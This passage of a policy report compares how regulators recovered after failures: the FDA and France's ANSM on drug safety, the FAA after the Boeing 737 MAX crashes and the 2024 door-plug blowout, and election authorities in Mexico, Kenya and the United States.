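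The ANSM has become better at finding dangers, though. In 2018 it and the health insurer set up a research group that can study prescriptions and hospital stays for almost the whole population. French studies of these records linked long-term use of the hormone drug cyproterone to brain tumours, and in 2019 the ANSM required brain scans and an annual consent form for patients taking it. The insurer's records had provided the most useful evidence in the Mediator scandal, confirming the drug's danger ten years earlier, and the agency now has a permanent way to study them.

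### How far the two agencies recovered

The FDA has become better at detecting risks and changing labels, but it has been slow to make companies finish studies. Its record on independence from industry is mixed, and the fees it collects from companies and its close contact with them remain a concern. Its independence from politicians has weakened sharply since 2025. Trust in the agency may have risen modestly after the 2007 law, but it then fell well below its 2009 level. The legal reforms have lasted, and Congress has extended the FDA's new powers, but staff cuts and changes in leadership make those powers harder to use.

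The French agency also monitors drugs better than its predecessor, Afssaps, though valproate and Levothyrox were serious failures. It relies less on drug companies for money than the FDA does, but it depends on ministers for its budget. Outsiders can check its experts' interests. No consistent series of polls shows whether the French public trusts it more than it trusted Afssaps. The agency and its disclosure rules have lasted since 2012, through several changes of government.

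## Aviation safety after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Government employees judge the evidence about new drugs, most of which companies supply. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, instead lets aircraft manufacturers' own staff make many of the judgements on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated oversight. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and revealed how little the FAA had known about a system it had approved. Congress changed the rules in 2020. In January 2024 a panel came off another 737 MAX in flight.

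### Who checks a new aircraft

Most aviation regulators delegate some work because they cannot employ specialists in every part of a modern airliner. The FAA delegates work to large companies through a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 people that year. The FAA office that supervised the unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

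A new design goes through five steps.

1. The FAA decides which safety rules apply. For a new version of an old aircraft, the company generally has to reassess only the parts it has changed and the parts those changes affect.
2. The company writes plans for showing that the design meets the rules. The FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of these plans for the MAX at the start, and more later.
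3. Company engineers carry out the tests and analyses. Members of the ODA unit then decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the results comply.
4. The FAA makes the decisions it has kept for itself, audits the unit and certifies the design.
5. Each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can issue itself or leave to the company.

Boeing employed the members of its ODA unit. Under an older system, the FAA had appointed individual company engineers and dealt with them directly, but under ODA the company chose them and they reported to managers inside the unit. Members had to try to settle any concern within the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers about some technical questions, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies would reverse this arrangement, because the government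 would employ the people doing the checking.

The review concluded that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays closely involved. But the FAA depended on Boeing for judgement as well as data, whereas Japan's regulator made its own judgement of the figures it received for Hamaoka.

### How MCAS passed through the system

The MAX was an update of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted in a new position, tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. If that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down when it didn't need to.

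Several of Boeing's delegated staff knew about parts of the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The certified version of MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the longer delay could more than double the movement. Four members of the ODA unit knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

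In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the unit approved the plan. In 2015 another member asked whether one failed sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the single sensor.

In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, Boeing managers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

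The paperwork made it hard to notice that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, and that Boeing had not updated its safety assessment to cover the change. The FAA had originally kept approval of the relevant safety documents for itself but later handed it to Boeing's unit. The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

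They also questioned Boeing's arithmetic. For a "hazardous" failure of MCAS, the required probability was no more than one in 10 million. Boeing assumed that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions only one-thousandth of the time, so the system itself could have a failure probability of

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

or one in 10,000. The reviewers did not consider this a standard way to show compliance. In both crashes, MCAS first activated during the ordinary climb after take-off.

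After the first crash, of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the FAA told airlines to add instructions for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix, the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019.

### Capture and concealment

The House committee blamed "regulatory capture", and some of its evidence supports the charge. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft FAA survey, 43 per cent of the safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much. When Boeing surveyed its employees who did delegated work for the FAA in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the international reviewers, who had no party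 interest, also reported signs of undue pressure.

MCAS itself is a weaker example of capture, because the FAA did not understand what it was approving. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software. Congress also bears some responsibility, because it expanded delegation in a law that took effect weeks before the Lion Air crash. In 1996, Congress had largely removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation, so the conflict of interest that damaged Britain's farm ministry was not the main problem. But Boeing's interests could still influence the FAA's decisions through delegation.

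### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the act makes it illegal to put undue pressure on staff to whom the FAA has delegated certification work, or to give them other work that conflicts with it. The ban applies to supervisors at companies that make large aircraft (PolicyRisk, *Title 49, §44742*). These companies must investigate complaints and send the results to the FAA.

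The ban on interference covers only conflicting duties and "blatant or egregious" conduct, such as harassment or threats, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. It might not cover a manager who quietly gives a troublesome engineer a smaller pay rise.

Since January 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each new member that a design company selects for the unit that acts on the FAA's behalf, according to the official text on GovInfo. The FAA can let a company appoint someone provisionally for up to 30 days, but the final decision remains with the FAA, according to CustomsMobile. The agency must also audit each unit at least once every seven years and assign its own advisers to the unit members who decide whether designs comply. The advisers give these members a direct contact at the FAA, which the members who worried about MCAS had lacked.

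Other provisions address Boeing's failure to disclose information to the FAA. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists new duties to disclose safety-critical systems and to assess flight controls using realistic assumptions about how pilots respond. The law also created confidential reporting channels, protected whistleblowers at manufacturers, and authorised more than $75 million over three years for the FAA to recruit and keep specialists.

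Congress later relaxed one requirement. Under the law, the FAA could not certify an airliner after December 2022 unless the aircraft had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, so Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements on every MAX. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10's approval in October 2026 triggered those requirements.

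### What foreign regulators did

Foreign regulators normally "validate" an American certificate by checking selected points instead of repeating the FAA's work. A Malaysian airline was carrying passengers on the MAX less than three months after the FAA approved it. Europe's regulator, EASA, had recommended that Boeing submit an analysis of how combined failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document.

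After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings of an international review a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation regulators. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Canada and the EU waited until January 2021, after completing their own reviews, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023.

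Foreign regulators have only partly returned to relying on the FAA's certification. Johnsson and Slutsken (2026), in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*, report that Canada's regulator has been conducting its own test flights of the MAX 10 near Seattle since the FAA approved it. It expects to finish in early 2027, and EASA is also in the last stages of its review. Both regulators are examining safety measures they demanded after the crashes.

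These decisions are good evidence of trust between regulators, because foreign specialists can judge the FAA's work far better than passengers can. Commercial rivalry may explain some of the foreign regulators' caution, since Airbus is European and China is developing its own airliners. Returning completely to the old habits would not necessarily be desirable, because foreign regulators had accepted the original MAX along with the FAA. Shorter reviews would be a sign of recovery if the quality of the FAA's work justified them.

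### The door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Boeing workers had opened the panel at the factory so that others could repair damaged rivets, but nobody recorded this, so no inspector knew to check the bolts.

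The accident was only a partial test of the 2020 law, because it resulted from a manufacturing error and the law mainly changed how Boeing and the FAA approve designs. But the law also required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks, and Boeing's procedures had not worked on the factory floor.

Taking back the work the FAA had delegated to Boeing would not have been enough to prevent the 2024 door plug blowout. The FAA had issued every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so a government inspector had cleared this aircraft, but by that stage the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been.

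The FAA limited Boeing to producing 38 MAX aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories of Boeing and its fuselage supplier. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" before the accident. The limit had little immediate effect, because investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks kept production well below it in 2024. Boeing reached 38 a month only in the second quarter of 2025, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. After that, the limit gave Boeing a stronger reason to improve than the $3.1 million in fines the FAA proposed that September, because airlines pay most of an aircraft's price on delivery.

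### The expert panel

According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 law was already studying Boeing when the door plug came off. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Some delegated staff doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, more than three years after Congress had acted to protect them.

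The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit, leaving fewer opportunities to interfere with members' work. But pslhub's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) records that Boeing could still retaliate against them through their salaries and the ranking that decided whom it would furlough first. The ban on "blatant" interference is poorly suited to preventing either.

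Like the Institute of Medicine's committee on drug safety, the panel had no mandate to investigate particular incidents, as a panel member told the Senate Commerce Committee. The panel was more useful as an early warning, because it had begun looking for weaknesses before the accident. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepts all the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA, and two for both.

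### The return of delegated powers

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From 29 September it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, for both the MAX and the 787. Boeing had lost that authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025).

After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that Boeing's checks and its own had produced similar findings, and it returned the job to Boeing in full on 20 July 2026. Comparing the findings was a sensible way to test delegated staff before trusting them again, but Boeing knew that the FAA was doing so. The findings would also have matched if both sets of inspectors had missed the same hidden defects.

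The FAA's better argument is that its inspectors can now spend more time watching critical stages of assembly, when someone could still see a missing bolt. This holds only if they do so as production rises. By the summer of 2026 the production limit had reached 47 aircraft a month (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*), and Boeing's next target is 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). Boeing must also pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from its new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

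The FAA still oversees aircraft design more closely than it did before the crashes. It certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) reports that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and crew alerts, some of the areas where it had missed the danger of MCAS.

### A separate accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the door-plug accident. It determines the causes of American transport accidents but cannot write safety rules, ground aircraft or fine companies. Congress made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975 because an investigator may have to blame the regulator. An FAA investigator might have to criticise a colleague's decision, much as the drug officials in the Vioxx case had to reconsider their own approvals.

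Having no regulatory powers helps the board in a similar way, because it has no rules or certificates of its own to defend. In June 2025 it blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its workers properly. It also found that the FAA's audits and enforcement had failed to make Boeing fix repeated problems with removing parts.

The National Transportation Safety Board depends on others to act on its recommendations. The FAA must respond to them but can reject them. Some have still had influence. In September 2019 the board asked the FAA to reconsider its assumptions about how pilots cope with several alarms at once, and Congress put a similar requirement into the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

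The National Transportation Safety Board's independence from the FAA does not protect it from the president. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown. The law allows dismissal only for a stated cause, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the courts would probably not enforce that limit.

### Verdict on aviation

The FAA now examines the riskiest parts of new designs more closely, but its oversight of Boeing's factories was still poor in 2024. The accident record can't yet show how much safer the reforms have made flying, because fatal airliner crashes were already rare before them, at about one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide.

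The FAA has become more independent of Boeing. It held back two new versions of the MAX for years and limited production of the others. The weak point is still that the FAA delegates checks to Boeing employees, whose pay and careers depend on the company they check.

Foreign regulators trust the FAA enough to build on its work, but not enough to accept the MAX 10 without their own tests. Public trust is harder to judge. Few passengers choose a flight by its aircraft model, so full planes are weak evidence of public trust.

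The 2020 law has lasted through two changes of president, though Congress relaxed one important deadline. Boeing regained full power to issue airworthiness certificates only in July 2026, so it is too early to know whether the FAA will stay as closely involved. The agency must decide by mid-2028 whether to renew Boeing's authorisation.

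## Election authorities after disputed results

An election authority oversees politicians, but politicians write its laws, set its budget and usually choose its members. Capture here means that one party gets the authority to favour it. Trust is also harder to earn, because a losing candidate has a reason to attack even an honest count. Mexico rebuilt its authority after a discredited election in 1988, and the new institute oversaw the ruling party's defeat in 2000. Kenya has replaced its commissioners repeatedly since 2007, but its commission has not won lasting trust.

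### Mexico's count of 1988

Mexico's interior minister, Manuel Bartlett, chaired the commission that ran the July 1988 presidential election. He belonged to the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which had governed since 1929. On election night, officials stopped releasing results and blamed the computer system. The PRI's candidate, Carlos Salinas, officially won with about half the vote. The commission never published figures for about 25,000 of the 55,000 polling stations, and Congress later agreed to destroy the ballots.

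Francisco Cantú (2019) trained a computer program to recognise altered numbers and ran it on images of more than 50,000 surviving tally sheets. It found signs of alteration on about a third of them. His method can't show who won, because the original numbers are often unrecoverable and some changes may have been honest corrections. But alteration on that scale is strong evidence that officials tampered with the count.

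### A separate institute

The PRI had lost the two-thirds majority it needed to change the constitution, so it negotiated an electoral reform with the conservative National Action Party (PAN). The Federal Electoral Institute opened in 1990. The ACE Project, an online reference on running elections, describes it as permanent and independent. The reform also introduced a new voter register and voter card, and party representatives at polling stations, according to a paper by the INE, the institute's successor.

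In practice the institute was not yet independent, because the interior minister still chaired its council. A 1994 reform gave more of the council's votes to citizens without party posts. Congress did not remove the minister until 1996, when it handed control to a president and eight councillors, whom the Chamber of Deputies chose by a two-thirds vote. Parties could join the council's debates but not vote. Congress also moved the electoral tribunal, which hears disputes, into the judiciary.

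The PRI lost its majority in the Chamber of Deputies in 1997 and the presidency in 2000. The institute had certified the defeat of the party that created it, which was much better evidence of its independence than the wording of the law. On election night in 2000, the outgoing PRI president, Ernesto Zedillo, recognised the victory of the PAN's Vicente Fox on television. His concession also helped, and the institute could not have forced him to make it.

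### The narrow result of 2006

In 2003 the PRI and the PAN chose a new council without the agreement of the main left-wing party. Three years later that party's candidate, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, lost to the PAN's Felipe Calderón by less than 0.6 percentage points. López Obrador alleged fraud and demanded a full recount. The tribunal ordered a recount at about 9 per cent of polling stations and upheld the result, while his supporters blocked the centre of Mexico City for weeks.

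Nobody has shown that the institute altered the outcome. But López Obrador's party had never accepted the people running the election, which made his accusations easier to believe. In 2007 Congress cut short the councillors' terms, widened the right to a recount in close races and stopped parties from buying broadcast advertising. A 2014 reform turned the institute into the National Electoral Institute (INE), with eleven councillors and more power over state elections.

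### Mexican trust over time

No single survey series covers the whole period, and the questions differ between surveys. In the Comparative National Elections Project, an academic survey, the share of Mexicans who thought their elections fully reliable fell from 50 per cent in 2006 to 46 per cent in 2012, a change small enough to be sampling error.

| Year | What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
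| 2006 | Elections fully reliable | 50% |
| 2012 | Elections fully reliable | 46% |
| 2013 | Trust in the old institute | 34% |
| 2020 | Trust in the INE | about 60% |
| September 2026 | Trust in the INE | 52% |

The 2013 figure comes from a survey for the institute, and the 2020 figure from the national statistics agency. Much of the rise between them probably followed the 2018 election, when López Obrador won the presidency by more than 30 points. His voters had been among the institute's harshest critics, and it had now declared their candidate the winner. *Public evaluations of electoral institutions in Mexico* (Medina Vidal and Ugues, 2015) had found that support for particular candidates helped predict people's opinion of the institute and the tribunal in 2006 and 2012.

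Trust in the INE in 2026 differs widely by party. Moreno (2026), in *El Instituto Electoral, en su etapa más polarizada*, reports that 69 per cent of supporters of Morena, the party López Obrador founded, trust the institute, compared with 39 per cent of opposition supporters. This 30-point gap is the widest since 2000. As recently as 2022 and 2023, opponents of the government had marched in large numbers to defend the institute.

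Trust in Mexico's electoral institution, the INE, is still high by regional standards. In the 2026 round of Latinobarómetro, a survey of Latin American countries, 53 per cent of Mexicans trusted their electoral institution, against an average of 34 per cent in 17 countries. Mexico's figure was close to those of Uruguay and Costa Rica, but Moreno (2026) points out in *La confianza electoral* that Mexico scored only 0.22 out of 1 on an index of liberal democracy, while the other two scored about 0.8. The index also covers courts and civil liberties, so it does not measure the INE alone, but the contrast suggests that public trust in an institution should not be taken as proof that it is trustworthy.

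Measured trust also depends on the survey. In July 2026 one of the institute's councillors put trust at 71 per cent, according to Diario de Yucatán's *INE conserva 71% de confianza ciudadana, afirma consejero nacional* (2026). None of the independent polls that year came close.

### The institute's position in 2026

As president, López Obrador tried three times to change the electoral system. The opposition blocked a constitutional reform in 2022 (Saavedra Herrera, 2026, *Bargaining Among Partners*). The second attempt, "Plan B", was a set of ordinary laws that would have removed most of the institute's career staff, by the institute's own estimate. The Supreme Court largely invalidated it (Harrison, *After Sheinbaum's Electoral Reform Stalls, What Comes Next?*). The coalition's own negotiators dropped another constitutional reform in 2024 (Saavedra Herrera, 2026).

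Mexico's opposition can no longer block constitutional amendments, which need a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress. In the June 2024 election, Morena and two smaller allies won a majority of votes but less than two-thirds. The constitution bars any party's share of seats from exceeding its share of votes by more than eight percentage points. The allies divided their winning candidates among the three parties so that none broke the limit, although their combined gap was more than twice as large as the limit. The electoral authorities accepted this over the opposition's objections, and defectors from the opposition gave the coalition the votes it lacked in the Senate. That October the coalition amended the constitution to stop courts from reviewing constitutional amendments.

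Claudia Sheinbaum, López Obrador's successor, proposed a new electoral reform in February 2026. It would have cut the cost of elections by a quarter, including money for the INE, and experts told the Associated Press (2026) that the changes could endanger the running of elections. On 11 March deputies voted for it by 259 to 234, about 70 votes short of the two-thirds it needed, because Sheinbaum's own allies opposed it. According to Saavedra Herrera, this was the only reform the allies blocked outright, and it threatened their own seats and funding. The INE therefore avoided the cuts because of a dispute over other matters, and a future reform may not meet the same opposition.

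Congress did pass narrower changes. An amendment that took effect in April applies the president's salary cap to electoral officials, and one in June makes foreign interference a ground for annulling an election. The Star's *Mexico's lower house rejects Sheinbaum's electoral reform, 'Plan B' looms* (2026) reports that experts think ordinary legislation, which needs only a simple majority, could still cut the institute's funds.

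The INE remains legally autonomous, and appointing its leaders still takes a two-thirds vote of deputies. That threshold once forced rival parties to agree, but the opposition can no longer block appointments. According to *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría* (Arellano, 2026), Morena and its allies now hold 365 of the 500 seats, more than the 334 they would need if every deputy attended. In April 2026 they used this majority to appoint three of the eleven councillors by 334 votes to 127, with the main opposition parties voting against (The Rio Times, 2026).

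If Mexico's deputies cannot agree on appointments to the National Electoral Institute, they choose by lottery from a shortlist, and if they fail to hold the lottery, the Supreme Court holds it. Guadalupe Taddei became the institute's president by lottery in 2023, after a technical committee had shortlisted 20 people for four vacancies. Mexico News Daily reported that President López Obrador welcomed the result and called Taddei "incapable of acting like the outgoing" president of the institute. A lottery does not correct a biased shortlist. If three of the five people on a list favour one party, there is a 60 per cent chance that one of them gets the seat.

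In September 2026, councillors and parties were already complaining that the INE had stopped making decisions collectively (Canchola, *Proceso electoral 2027 arranca entre cuestionamientos al INE*, 2026). Taddei then resigned over allegations about contracts and conflicts of interest, which she called unproven (The Rio Times, *Mexico's Election Chief to Resign on 26 Oct*, 2026). In a November poll, nearly half of Mexicans said they had little or no confidence that the INE could guarantee fair elections in 2027 (El Financiero, *Crisis en el INE*, 2026).

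The four living former presidents who held full appointments at the institute between 1996 and 2023 all asked deputies to choose the next president by consensus. One of them, Luis Carlos Ugalde, said that the INE could still recover if its new leader had the parties' respect (Gómez, 2026, *Urgen expresidentes del INE relevo y por consenso*). Ricardo Monreal, Morena's leader in the chamber, said he wanted all six party groups to agree (Castellanos, 2026, *Reactiva San Lázaro negociación para elegir a la nueva presidenta del INE*). But he did not expect a vote until late January (unomasuno, 2026, *Diputados y consejeros a favor de nombrar titular del INE hasta 2027*), and the PAN has gone to court over the delay. Blanca Yassahara Cruz García leads the institute in the meantime.

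### Kenya's crisis of 2007

In 1997, Kenya's parties informally agreed that the opposition could nominate some members of the Electoral Commission of Kenya. Before the December 2007 election, President Mwai Kibaki ignored that agreement and filled the vacancies himself. The commission then declared him the winner over Raila Odinga by about 230,000 votes, but its chairman, Samuel Kivuitu, told reporters he did not know whether Kibaki had won. More than 1,100 people died in the violence after the election, and hundreds of thousands fled their homes.

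The two sides formed a joint government and appointed an independent inquiry under Johann Kriegler, a retired South African judge. Kriegler's commission reported in September 2008 that nobody could establish the true result. Some polling stations in both candidates' strongholds had reported implausibly high turnout, officials had made gross errors in adding up the votes, and the register probably included more than a million dead people. The commission recommended overhauling or replacing the electoral body, and parliament abolished it that December.

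An interim commission took over in 2009. It registered voters from scratch and ran the 2010 referendum on a new constitution, sending results electronically and announcing them quickly. Kenyans generally accepted the outcome, but the yes side won by about two to one, so small errors could not have changed the result. A permanent body, the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC), replaced the interim one in 2011 and kept its chairman, Ahmed Issack Hassan.

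### Two new teams and a split

In the IEBC's first general election, in March 2013, many devices for identifying voters failed, and so did the system for sending results. Uhuru Kenyatta avoided a second round by only about 8,000 votes, and the Supreme Court upheld his victory. After street protests in 2016, politicians negotiated the departure of Hassan and his colleagues, who left with pay-offs. Their successors, under Wafula Chebukati, took office in January 2017 and had less than seven months to prepare for the next election.

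In September 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's re-election by four votes to two, the first time a court in Africa had overturned a presidential result. The majority found serious irregularities in how officials transmitted and verified results. The Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) also did not give the court full access to its computer servers, so the judges inferred that the petitioners' claims about the system might be true. The IEBC reran the election in October, but the opposition candidate, Raila Odinga, boycotted it. One commissioner fled to the United States and resigned before the vote. Three more resigned in 2018, leaving three of the original seven. Parliament did not fill the empty seats until September 2021, eleven months before the next election.

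In August 2022 Chebukati declared that William Ruto had beaten Odinga by 50.49 to 48.85 per cent. Four of the seven commissioners disowned the result at a separate press conference. They said the four candidates' published percentages added up to 100.01, and that the excess represented about 142,000 votes. The excess came from rounding, and 0.01 per cent of the 14.2 million valid votes is about 1,400. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the result and criticised the four commissioners for not backing up their objections.

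Three of the dissenters resigned and a tribunal recommended the removal of the fourth. The other three commissioners' terms ended in January 2023, so the IEBC had no commissioners for two and a half years. In that time it could not hold by-elections, and it missed a constitutional deadline for redrawing constituencies. After talks between the government and the opposition, Parliament changed the panel that selects commissioners. A new chairman, Erastus Ethekon, and six other commissioners took office in July 2025 after a court challenge. Their first general election is due in August 2027.

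### Why replacement did not bring lasting trust

In Afrobarometer's surveys across Africa, only a minority of Kenyans said after the violence that they trusted their electoral commission "somewhat" or "a lot". By 2011 a majority trusted the interim commission, but trust in its successor had fallen below half again before the 2022 election. The average across 36 African countries was about 50 per cent in 2014 and 2015, so Kenya's later figures are disappointing but not unusual.

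New election commissioners can therefore win trust in Kenya, at least until they have to declare the winner of a close presidential race. Replacing the commissioners did not change what politicians could gain by influencing them. Each side also learned that enough pressure could remove a commission it disliked, which gave losing candidates a reason to attack even commissioners who had done nothing wrong.

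The commission also lost experience when its members were replaced. Several teams had only months to prepare, and because members left together, no commissioner remained to explain what had gone wrong last time. Staggered terms would have avoided this. Most of the permanent staff stayed, which preserved some knowledge but meant that the people who bought the equipment and ran the computers could keep their jobs when the commissioners changed.

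In Mexico, by contrast, the parties changed the rules several times over six years, and the councillors who ran the 2000 election had already run the one in 1997. Mexico also had a stronger state and no violence comparable to Kenya's in 2007, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

### Winners and losers in the United States

The United States shows that trust in elections can change greatly while the institutions that run them stay much the same. Thousands of state and local offices, rather than a national body, count the votes. The federal election commissions have much narrower duties, and a president can now probably dismiss their members. After each of the last two presidential elections, the Pew Research Center asked voters whether officials across the country had run the election well.

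| Said the election was run very or somewhat well | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 21% | 93% |
| Biden or Harris voters | 94% | 84% |
| All voters | 59% | 88% |
| Winner–loser gap | 73 points | 9 points |

Trust among Trump voters rose by 72 points in four years. Some states tightened their rules on postal voting, and Congress clarified how it counts electoral votes, but largely the same offices counted ballots in much the same way. They had not done badly in 2020 either. Georgia recounted about five million presidential ballots by hand and confirmed that Biden had won, and courts rejected dozens of lawsuits alleging fraud or other violations. The obvious explanation for the rise is that Trump told his supporters in 2020 that officials had stolen the election, and then won in 2024.

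Most Harris voters still thought officials had run the election well even though she lost, probably because she conceded the next day and no prominent Democrat claimed fraud. The size of the gap between the two sides' voters thus depends heavily on what the losing candidate says.

This limits the use of trust as a measure of recovery. Someone who saw only the overall 29-point rise in trust might credit a reform, when the main change was who had won. Trust among the losing side is more informative, especially if it holds up after each party has lost in turn. Even that can mislead, because losers sometimes have good reason for suspicion, and a survey can't establish whether they do. Mexican opposition supporters who distrust the INE, for instance, have watched the governing coalition appoint councillors without the opposition.

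### What cross-national studies find

Sarah Birch (2008) compared voters' opinions after 28 elections held between 1996 and 2002. Confidence was higher under proportional representation and where the state helped to fund parties, but it was no higher in countries with formally independent electoral bodies. One likely reason is that old democracies, such as those in northern Europe, often let ministries or local councils run elections, and people trust those elections anyway. Countries tend to create independent bodies because people distrust their elections, so a simple comparison can make independence look useless or even harmful.

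Guillermo Rosas (2010) studied Latin America, where this problem is smaller because most countries have a separate electoral body. He found clearer benefits of autonomy among politicians than among ordinary citizens, which makes sense because politicians deal with the authority directly and know who chose its members.

Later researchers separated independence in law from independence in practice. Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett (2019), using data on 72 countries, found that formal independence helps mainly to the extent that officials can act without interference. Nicholas Kerr and Anna Lührmann (2017) found that people trusted elections more where electoral bodies were autonomous in practice. They also found that media freedom affects trust, because people who never hear about manipulation have less reason to distrust an election.

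In most of these studies, experts rate how independent an authority is in practice, and they may rate it more generously if they have just seen an election go smoothly. Samples of 28 elections or 72 countries are also small once researchers control for wealth, corruption and the age of a democracy. Most of the studies compare countries at about the same time, so they cannot show what happens to trust when a country reforms its authority. On the evidence so far, independence in practice probably helps, but a new law alone is unlikely to help much.

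### Three ways to reassure the losing side

**Appointment by cross-party agreement** lets each major party veto candidates, so those appointed should be people whom no major party fears. A losing party will also find it harder to denounce officials it helped to choose. The history of both countries fits this. Mexico's 1996 council, which the parties had agreed on, oversaw a peaceful change of power. The eventual losers had not accepted Mexico's 2003 council or Kenya's 2007 commission, and neither body could settle the disputes it faced. But these are only a handful of elections, and the results in Mexico in 2006 and Kenya in 2007 were also extremely close.

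Cross-party appointment can fail in two ways. Parties may divide the seats among themselves and each send a loyalist, which leaves the council balanced but partisan. Kenya's split in 2022 shows how damaging open factions can be, although that divide had more to do with when the commissioners had joined than with party. A supermajority rule also stops working once one coalition wins enough legislative seats to meet it alone, as in Mexico. Reserving some nominations for the opposition, or requiring support from at least one party outside the government, would not depend on the size of the majority.

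**Published polling-station results.** Poll workers count the ballots in front of party agents and record the totals on a form. If the election authority publishes an image of every form, anyone can add up the totals and compare them with the official result. In 2022 Kenya's electoral commission, the IEBC, posted forms from more than 46,000 polling stations. Journalists and volunteers reached totals close to those its chair, Wafula Chebukati, later announced, and the Supreme Court found no significant differences between the online forms and the paper originals. The commissioners' quarrel therefore did much less damage than it would have done in 2007, because people could check the result without relying on either faction.

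Publishing polling-station results protects the adding up of votes, which is where much of the 1988 tampering seems to have happened. It can't reveal bought votes or intimidation, or expose a false form that every agent at the polling station signed. But unlike cross-party appointment, it still works when people distrust the election authority.

**Court review.** A losing candidate who can go to an independent court has an alternative to street protest. Kenya's judges showed in 2017 that a challenge could succeed, which may have made the decision against Odinga in 2022 easier to accept. But when a well-functioning court annuls an election, it can lower trust in the election commission by showing the public that the commission failed. Judges may also face attacks for their decisions. Kenyatta called the Kenyan judges crooks, and gunmen shot the deputy chief justice's bodyguard the day before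 the court was to hear a last-minute request to postpone the repeat election. Only two judges appeared, too few to hear the request.

Mexico's courts are a weaker safeguard now than when they struck down Plan B. A 2024 reform removed about 7,000 judges and replaced appointment with popular elections. According to Saavedra Herrera, turnout in the first election, in 2025, was roughly 13 per cent, and factions of the governing coalition handed out lists of preferred candidates.

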